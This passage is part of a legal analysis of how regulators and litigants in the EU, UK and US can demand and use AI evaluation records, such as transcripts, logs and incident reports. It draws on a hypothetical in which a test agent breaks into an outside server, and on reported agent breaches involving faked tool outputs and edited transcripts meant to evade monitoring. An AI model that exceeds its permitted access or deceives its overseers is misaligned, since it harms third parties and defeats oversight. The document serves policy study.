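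The AI Act has a looser restriction that covers only part of the AI Office's work. Besides general-purpose models, the AI Office supervises some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Article 75a(8), in Osborne Clarke's text, lets it use the information it collects with its powers over these systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The AI Office could not use a transcript obtained this way to build a competition case, but it could use it for a fine under the AI Act, even if it first requested the transcript to check something else.

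Articles 91 and 92 contain no such sentence, so a company could receive one request about its chatbot that carries the restriction and another about the model inside the chatbot that does not.

The implementing rules don't fill this gap. Article 8(10) restricts how people may use documents they obtain through access to the Commission's file. These people are mainly the outside lawyers and technical experts of the developer under investigation, and they may use the documents only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. The rules do not restrict the Commission's own use in this way, and they specifically preserve its ability to disclose and use information it needs to prove an infringement.

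Under the same rules, anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission for a fining case agrees that the Commission may show them to the other side through these arrangements. If the evaluator in the server case sent in its notes without the Commission demanding them, the developer's lawyers could probably read all of them, except where the Commission found that the harm from disclosure outweighed the developer's need to defend itself.

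A developer that wanted to hold the Commission to its stated purpose would have to argue from more general rules. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality provision, requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The developer could combine these requirements with the duty to state a purpose in every request.

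It could also cite *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use evidence outside the purpose of the investigation that produced it, relying partly on companies' rights of defence. But in the same judgment the Court allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry into something it had come across by chance, which is a form of derivative use. And if the stated purpose is to assess compliance with the AI Act, a fine under the Act falls within that purpose.

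### Passing results to other authorities

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Under the article's fourth paragraph, authorities keep their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and anyone required to provide information under national criminal law must still do so.

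If the outside firm in the server case were in Belgium, the Commission could therefore tell a Belgian authority responsible for the AI Act about the intrusion, and could probably send it the transcript too. The Belgian authority would have to keep the developer's secrets but could act on what it learned. It is less clear whether an authority that enforces a different law, such as data protection law, could use the transcript itself as evidence. It would be safer for that authority to ask the developer for the transcript again under its own powers.

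The Act also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Under such an arrangement, answers that OpenAI gave the Commission could reach the FTC. No public report shows that this has happened.

A journalist would find it harder to get the transcript from the Commission. The EU's law on public access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, and the Commission could rely on both.

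### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

EU law gives companies only limited protection against self-incrimination. In the leading case, *Orkem v Commission* (1989), which also concerned competition law, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over documents and provide facts, even if these help to prove an infringement. It may not compel answers in which the company would have to admit the infringement, because the Commission has the burden of proving that. The Court based this limit on the rights of defence, a general principle of EU law, so it probably also applies to requests under the AI Act.

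In the server case, the Commission could demand the transcript, the configuration files and the emails about them. It could also ask who set up the network and when the developer learned of the intrusion. It probably could not ask why the developer had failed to take adequate precautions, since any direct answer would admit the failure.

*Orkem* would not protect the agent's written remark that it knew the intrusion was not allowed. The remark was already in a document before the Commission asked for anything, and the Commission did not force the company to make it. *Orkem* would also be of little use against the questions of 6 November, because the number of incidents, their location and the models involved are matters of fact.

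### Protection from fines in a sandbox

The AI Act protects some companies from fines if they test in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system, usually before the system goes on sale. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same protection applies to other laws if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply.

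If the server test had taken place in a sandbox, the supervising authority could have read the whole transcript but could not have fined the developer. This protection depends on the developer having kept to the plan, and a plan for a closed test presumably wouldn't include a live internet connection. The mistake that exposed the developer to a fine might therefore also remove its protection. Even if the developer kept that protection, the authority could suspend the test and the outside firm could claim compensation.

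The rules on the final report are more generous to the company. The authority writes an exit report on what it and the company learned. The Commission may read the report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. If the company later seeks approval for its system, the authorities and certification bodies that assess it must take the report "positively into account".

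No public report places any of the 2026 incidents in a sandbox. It's also uncertain how much a sandbox's protection from fines would help the developer of a general-purpose model. Sandboxes are for AI systems, and the ban on fines refers to "the authorities" just after mentioning the national authority that gives guidance, so the Commission could argue that its own power to fine under Article 101 is separate.

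### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it is not a regulator. It tests models with developers' agreement and cannot demand a transcript or stop a release. If AISI had run the server test, it would have the transcript but could do little with it directly except study it, tell the developer and other parts of government what it had found, and perhaps publish.

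Voluntary access can still be substantial. By May 2026 AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, however, had by then offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed, even though the Commission would gain the power to fine it less than three months later. AISI's access to Mythos may therefore owe as much to its greater experience of testing such models as to its inability to punish developers.

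The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the limits on what AISI may do with a transcript come mostly from its agreement with the developer and from general law. The agreement could forbid AISI from passing the transcript to, for example, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. If the agreement didn't mention this, the developer would have to rely on the law of confidence, under which a public body can sometimes justify disclosure in the public interest.

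Outsiders can also ask AISI for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department could refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests, but would normally have to weigh these against the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption for confidential information requires no such balancing under the Act, but covers only information the department obtained from someone else. The developer's description of its safeguards would clearly qualify. A transcript of AISI's own test is a harder case, because AISI wrote the questions and the developer's model produced the answers.

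## What may US authorities do with evaluation results?

The US government also tests AI models with developers' agreement. The FTC doesn't run these tests, but it is the agency most likely to punish a developer for what they reveal. No federal law specifically covers the companies that build the most capable models, and they have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. The FTC therefore relies on a consumer-protection law that applies to almost any business. California, New York and Illinois have written laws specifically for AI developers, but a developer can comply with their incident-reporting rules without handing over any transcripts.

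### When a test contradicts a safety claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

Test results can show that a claim was false. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without competent evidence.

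In the hypothetical server case, the developer might have told customers that its agents cannot reach the internet during hacking tests. The transcript would show this was untrue. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could reply that customers choose a product for how it performs and don't care how the company tests models they can't buy. If it had said only that it takes safety seriously, a court might find the statement too vague to mislead anyone.

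A developer can't avoid the problem by not testing. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a developer that advertised secure test environments without checking them could be liable for making that claim without evidence. Making fewer specific claims would reduce this risk more than running fewer tests.

Voluntary promises can also count as claims. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Accord has no legal force of its own, but the FTC has often acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary codes, such as the Privacy Shield rules on transferring personal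 data from Europe. If a signatory told customers it had the promised controls and its test records showed otherwise, the FTC could bring the same kind of case.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that anyone made a false statement. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The outside firm in the server case could not have avoided the intrusion because it didn't know about the test, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers. But if the agent only looked around and left, the injury may not be substantial. The developer would also argue that hacking tests benefit the public by finding dangers before a model goes on sale.

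The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. To recover money for customers, it generally has to bring a further case and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An internal report of an earlier escape might matter more in that further case than in the original deception case, where the FTC does not have to prove knowledge.

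Evaluation records may also help the FTC decide what to order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to overhaul its data security, because the FTC hadn't specified what the company had to do or stop doing. With the configuration files from the server case, the FTC could name the network setting that failed and require the developer to check it before each test.

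### What the FTC may do with documents it demands

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic received civil investigative demands from the FTC, which issued them under Section 20 of the FTC Act. A demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. The recipient has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

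Under Section 20, the FTC can demand relevant material from any person who may have it. It could therefore demand the server transcript from an independent evaluator that held the only copy, and a confidentiality agreement with the developer would not by itself excuse the evaluator. The European Commission's power to request information under the AI Act extends only to the developer.

The FTC can also require written answers and testimony. A US company has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so it lacks even the limited protection that *Orkem* gives companies in the EU. Its executives have the privilege as individuals, so they could refuse to answer a question if a truthful answer might lead to criminal charges against them personally.

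Section 21 of the Act controls what happens to the documents afterwards. Outsiders cannot get them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main federal law on public access to records, if the developer produced them in response to a demand. The same applies if it handed them over voluntarily in place of one. In general, only authorised FTC staff may examine them without the developer's consent, but there are important exceptions:

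- Congress can obtain the documents. The FTC must tell the developer at once if a committee asks for information that the developer marked as confidential.
- Federal and state law enforcement agencies can have them if an official certifies that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement.
- Some foreign agencies can have them on similar terms, normally for investigating conduct much like what the FTC's own laws prohibit.
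- In a case before a court or an FTC judge, the rules of that proceeding determine what becomes public.

These rules mainly restrict who sees the transcript. They do not require the FTC to use it only in the investigation that prompted the demand. If the agency demanded the transcript while examining a developer's advertising and found evidence of weak security in it, the agency could probably use the same transcript in an unfairness case.

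State attorneys general may gain the most from the exception for law enforcement. Many state consumer laws allow fines for a first violation. Arkansas, for instance, is asking for $10,000 per violation in its suit against OpenAI. The FTC could therefore give a state, without the developer's consent, a transcript that the FTC itself could not use to obtain a fine.

It could also give the transcript to the Justice Department. According to CNA, federal prosecutors could use existing fraud, securities and computer crime laws, arguing that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct. Proving that would be hard in the server case, where the open connection was a mistake, unless other records showed that someone had noticed it and let the test continue.

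A developer should not assume that Section 21 protects incident notices sent to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Although the FTC's chairman co-chairs the task force, these notices aren't responses to an FTC demand.

### What developers must report to the states

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains California's SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The Act relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to check their claims. It also includes penalties, so the evidence can be used against the companies that supply it.

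SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws, which are largely modelled on it, take effect in January 2027. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

| Law | Main reports | Who receives them | Access under public-records law | Possible use in enforcement | Maximum penalty |
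|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Both kinds of report are exempt | The office may send incident reports to state agencies and the federal government | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risks | Department of Financial Services | Trade secrets and some investigation records are exempt, at least | The recipient is itself a regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
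| Illinois SB 315 | Critical incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risks; annual audit from 2028 | State emergency agency and attorney general | Trade secrets are exempt, at least | The attorney general receives incident reports directly | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current filing |

The deadline falls to 24 hours in all three states if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

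A California incident report can be very short. The reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not transcripts. The attorney general might find the report most useful as proof of when the developer knew about the problem.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Private parties cannot sue over a developer's failure to comply, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the attorney general's office, but it must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national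 security. The section of SB 53 on these reports does not bar the attorney general from using them as evidence.

The summaries of internal-use risks have more protection. Developers submit them confidentially, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The provision on passing reports to other authorities covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention these summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise restrictions of this kind because the summaries may contain the earliest signs of danger in models the public has not seen. They would prefer state agencies to share the information with those who can act on it, under clear confidentiality rules.

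Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. METR points out in a comparison of the laws that the framework is binding, so a developer can be fined for breaking its own commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

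Evaluation results could decide a dispute of this sort. Developers commonly promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they test whether it has. A score above that level, together with evidence that the developer released the model without the promised safeguards, could be enough to prove a violation. The FTC can also compare the statements in these published documents with the records behind them.

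### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

If the break-in at Hugging Face had been reportable, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state by 4 August, 15 days after the company discovered its agents' role. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

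SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena say the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm. The Act sets the level for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

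The break-in did none of these things. The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The reporting rules exempt deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to test for it. Mission Local describes the rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is. The agents were in a hacking evaluation that OpenAI had not designed to find out whether they would deceive the company, so Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition was arguably met.

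They were less sure about deception when they wrote in July, because public accounts did not cover whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report partly filled that gap by describing faked tool outputs and attempts to edit transcripts. Although the fakes were easy to notice, the argument that the agents were trying to subvert monitoring is stronger now than when Snow spoke.

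The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet. The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, and Arnold and Llerena regard it as quite remote from the mass harm described in the Act. One could answer that the participation of about 700 agents in an unplanned attack is evidence of what more capable agents might do. But a developer deciding within 15 days could reasonably conclude that this evidence isn't enough to meet the requirement.

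California's officials therefore had a defensible reading of the Act. The result is odd for a law meant to gather evidence, because the state often needs an investigation to know whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. In the server case, a transcript in which the agent admits it knew the intrusion was forbidden would probably not be reportable either, because the remark doesn't show that the agent deceived the developer.

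Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked two state agencies for proposals to widen the Act. He wants it to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the agencies' recommendations are due by 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends going further by including near misses and incidents in training and evaluation, and by specifying which data developers must preserve.

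According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would then have more records, but the state would get more information only if they also had to report what their monitoring found.

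### Audits in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework and published the required reports, but will not judge whether the models are safe. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

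The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material departures and the reasons for them. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general, who can ask for more access. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that.

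An Illinois developer may therefore have to pay for an auditor's report that it broke the law and send a copy to the attorney general, who can sue it. The report's usefulness to the attorney general will depend partly on what the auditor tests. If a developer promises in its framework that all hacking tests will run without an internet connection, an auditor who reads only the written procedures might miss the mistake in the server case, while one who samples network logs could find it.

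In autumn 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Crowell & Moring describe as creating a process for validating auditors. This differs from the Illinois audit because it concerns who is fit to do the work, not what a developer must give the state. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and in his September order Newsom asked his agencies how the state could require independent verification of safety frameworks.

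When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, the bill would have let a developer with a certificate from an approved private body use it in its defence if someone sued over an injury or damage that its model had caused. Crowell & Moring's short account of the enacted laws doesn't mention this protection, which is only weak evidence about whether it was kept. A developer would need to find it in the enacted text before relying on it.

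### Federal testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the president has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, it was to get access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on safety. It needs no agreement to test models whose developers publish the weights, and has tested Chinese models of this kind.

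In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, has its own centre for AI security.

CAISI is not a regulator, so if it had run the server test, it could not have fined the developer or blocked the release. Other parts of government could still have used its findings, for example to decide whether to buy the model.

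The agreement with the developer would be the first limit on passing the transcript to an enforcement agency. If it promised only confidentiality, the parties might dispute whether it barred this, so a developer that wanted protection from enforcement would need a clause saying what the testers may use the transcript for and which other agencies may have it.

General law fills some of the gaps, mainly by limiting public access. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company. As with AISI in the UK, it isn't obvious that this exemption covers transcripts that the government's own testers produced. If the parties used a cooperative research and development agreement, a common contract for joint work with federal laboratories, the agency may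 protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. The NSA has much broader protection, since a 1959 law allows it to withhold information about its activities.

None of these laws clearly prevents one federal agency from sharing a transcript with another for enforcement. The NSA may even have a duty to do so. Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work, requires intelligence agencies to report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the attorney general under agreed procedures. An NSA tester who read that an AI agent had broken into an outside firm's server might have to consider reporting it, regardless of what the developer expected when it offered access.

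### The October guidance on incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance on what developers should keep and report when an agent misbehaves during training or testing. NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISSI, and CISA is the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The ten practices are voluntary and draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

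The guidance covers far more than SB 53 does. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require injury or deception. The guidance also covers near misses if the risk of an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusion in the server case would almost certainly qualify as incidents.

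Under the guidance, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet that definition, which would weaken the FTC chairman's claim that the systems were following their instructions.

Developers should keep enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green list the details in the National Law Review:

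- the model's weights and the saved intermediate versions from its training, as far as the investigation needs them
- the test environment, with its sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected
- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that allow investigators to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and written reasoning

Rejected actions may be particularly useful to an authority. If the agent in the server case had tried ten times to reach the internet before it succeeded, those attempts could show that the developer had time to notice. Under the guidance, developers should also have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Evidence checked this way should be harder to challenge than METR's August analysis, which relied heavily on an OpenAI model.

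Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident there. They should also make all reports that existing law requires. After that, the agencies ask them to voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, including why the agent acted as it did. In the server case, the injured firm could receive the agent's damaging remark directly from the developer before filing a claim.

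US law already has a model for limiting how the government uses such reports. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, federal and state authorities generally may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. They can still act on the same facts if they learn them from another source. The protection covers only reports under the 2022 Act, so a voluntary report to CAISSI about an agent's behaviour isn't covered merely because CISA helped write the guidance.

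The guidance is voluntary, but ignoring it could have legal consequences. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect its practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. An FTC lawyer bringing an unfairness case could ask why the developer left out a recommended control.

Federal guidance can also gain legal force through SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option would break California law if it failed to follow the document. The October guidance might not qualify, because it makes reporting to CAISSI and the NSA voluntary. More federal guidance is coming, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further work on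 logs, forensic evidence and the sharing of incident information.

The October guidance does not address privilege, according to the Epstein Becker Green lawyers. They advise companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that some of the resulting reports may be privileged. They also recommend that, before an incident happens, companies reconcile the new advice on preserving records with their existing deletion and privacy rules.

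## Can evaluation records be obtained and used in a lawsuit?

In the United States, someone who sues a developer can usually obtain its evaluation records and use them in the lawsuit. They can demand any record that is relevant to the case and not privileged, and no general privilege covers safety evaluations. A developer can protect some records by having lawyers commission the tests for a lawsuit, but most tests are run for other purposes.

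The outside firm in the hypothetical server case could therefore sue the developer in federal court without waiting for a regulator. It might also be able to sue the evaluator if the evaluator's staff left the internet connection open.

### Keeping the transcript

A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. In the server case, the developer's duty probably begins on the day the evaluator reports the intrusion.

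Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if an electronic record is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the court may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court can tell the jury to assume the record was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

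If the developer's system deleted the logs on its normal schedule before anyone noticed the intrusion, a court is unlikely to penalize the developer. It would be much harder to excuse letting the scheduled deletions continue after someone noticed. An evaluator could also accidentally destroy evidence by saving a corrected log over the original.

### What the injured firm can demand

In discovery, the firm could ask for the transcript, the configuration files, staff emails and the records of other runs. The request must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The firm could also subpoena an evaluator it hadn't sued.

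The developer might offer only the run in which the agent escaped. OpenAI tried something similar in a group of New York copyright cases, where news organisations and authors wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. It proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that the other logs mattered too, because they bore on OpenAI's fair use defence (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order sufficiently protected users' privacy.

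In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Those logs were customers' conversations. Test transcripts usually raise fewer privacy concerns, so a developer who objects to handing them over would have to rely more on trade secrets and cost. The uneventful runs are relevant in the server case because without them no one can calculate how often the agent escapes.

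A court can limit the burden by ordering a random sample. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that Anthropic's Claude models reproduce song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). Both sides expected about 6 in every 100,000 records to be of the kind they were looking for, and both accepted a confidence level of 95%. They disagreed about the margin of error. The usual formula for the sample size is

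n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × e²)

where p is the expected share and e is the margin of error as a fraction of that share. Anthropic wanted a margin of 25%, which works out at about 1 million records. The publishers wanted 5%, or about 26 million. The judge chose 11.3%, which gives 5 million records, of which about 300 should be relevant.

A developer will rarely run one test millions of times, so its runs without an escape may prove less than it hopes. If an agent escapes once in every 1,000 runs on average, a set of 500 runs has about a 60% chance of containing no escapes.

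The firm could also question people under oath. The *Concord* publishers won two and a half hours to question Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). A company must properly prepare any witness it names to speak for it. Wang found in March that OpenAI had not done so, in a ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

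Plaintiffs in one case can obtain testimony given in another. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give the New York plaintiffs the testimony of three executives from Elon Musk's suit against the company. If the developer's engineers testified about the server test, other claimants might get the transcript too.

### Why lawyers can protect only some records

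Attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told the company's lawyer that the internet connection was open must still answer if the firm asks whether it was open.

Courts also check whether a message that a company claims is privileged really concerned legal advice. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over a set of emails and Slack messages, including some about deleting training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

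A separate rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a party or its representatives, including consultants, prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get equivalent information, but it can almost never get the parts that reveal a lawyer's thinking.

*In re Capital One* (2020) was about whether a company could get this protection by putting a law firm in charge of an investigation. Capital One, a bank, had a standing contract under which the security company Mandiant would respond to cyber incidents. After discovering a data breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and Mandiant agreed to work under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank refused.

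In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without that prospect. Capital One had to prove that Mandiant would not have, and failed. Mandiant's work under the lawyers' direction was almost identical to what it had already promised the bank. Capital One first paid from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense, and relabelled later payments as legal expenses only after making them. It also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested it needed the report for business reasons. On 25 June 2020, District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld an order requiring Capital One to produce the report.

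The decision concerned only work product and doesn't bind other courts. But the case for protection under the second question would be even weaker for most safety evaluations than it was for Mandiant's report. Developers test models to decide whether to release them and to meet commitments in their safety frameworks, and they would do so even if nobody ever sued. The server transcript is an easy case because the agent produced it during an ordinary test.

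An investigation after the intrusion has a better chance of being protected. Trenga suggested that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. In two earlier data-breach cases he discussed, involving Target and Experian, courts had protected reports prepared for lawyers. Target had also separately investigated how its breach happened, without claiming privilege over that investigation. The developer in the server case could likewise have its engineers find and fix the fault while a second team helped its lawyers assess the company's liability, though the firm could still demand the engineers' report.

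The *Experian* court reasoned that if Mandiant's report had been meant mainly for fixing the problem, the company would have given the full report to its response team. A company that wants protection from disclosure therefore has a reason to keep its most thorough analysis away from the people who could use it, which could make the repair work worse.

A company that shares a document with outsiders is less likely to lose work-product protection than attorney-client privilege. It normally keeps work-product protection unless the disclosure makes it likely that an opponent will get the document. But most federal appeals courts have held that if a company voluntarily gives a protected document to a regulator that is investigating the company, it can't then withhold the document from private claimants.

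### When critics want to keep their own tests private

People who sue AI companies also test models, and they too have tried to withhold the results that don't help them.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman included ChatGPT's answers in their complaint as evidence that OpenAI had copied their books. OpenAI accused them of cherry-picking and asked for the rest of their tests. A magistrate judge agreed with OpenAI, treating the tests as factual work product and holding that the authors had given up that protection by relying on some of them. He also thought that OpenAI couldn't recreate the tests without the exact prompts and settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

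District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August 2024. Lawyers had written the prompts, so in her view the prompts revealed the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to disclose the prompts, outputs and settings behind the examples in their complaint, but not the unsuccessful tests, as Bloomberg Law reported.

The *Concord* publishers had similar success at first. In May 2025 van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that the undisclosed tests were work product. The publishers had already produced the nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs they relied on, and she rejected Anthropic's request for everything else as too broad. But she allowed Anthropic to ask again once it was clear what the publishers would try to prove.

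The publishers then planned to use their investigators' results to argue that Claude's safeguards against reproducing lyrics didn't work, which made the failed attempts much more important. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) describes an intermediate ruling in which the judge ordered the publishers to count the successful and failed prompts in a set of 15,000. In December she ordered them to produce every prompt that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the suit began, including those drafted by lawyers, along with the outputs. The publishers could still withhold prompts that lawyers had submitted themselves, as well as the prompts and outputs from the investigation before the suit, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026).

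Both outcomes seem right. The *Tremblay* plaintiffs used a few outputs as examples, while the *Concord* publishers wanted to prove a claim about how well the safeguards worked in general. A result that an investigator gets on every attempt supports that claim far better than one that takes a hundred attempts.

Suppose the injured firm's lawyers hire testers who repeat the hacking exercise 200 times, and the agent escapes three times. The firm could probably keep the records of these runs private if it used them only to decide whether to sue. If its expert told the jury that the agent escapes easily, the developer should be able to get the records of the other 197 runs. The same principle should stop a developer from citing its clean tests in its defence while claiming work-product protection for the unfavourable ones.

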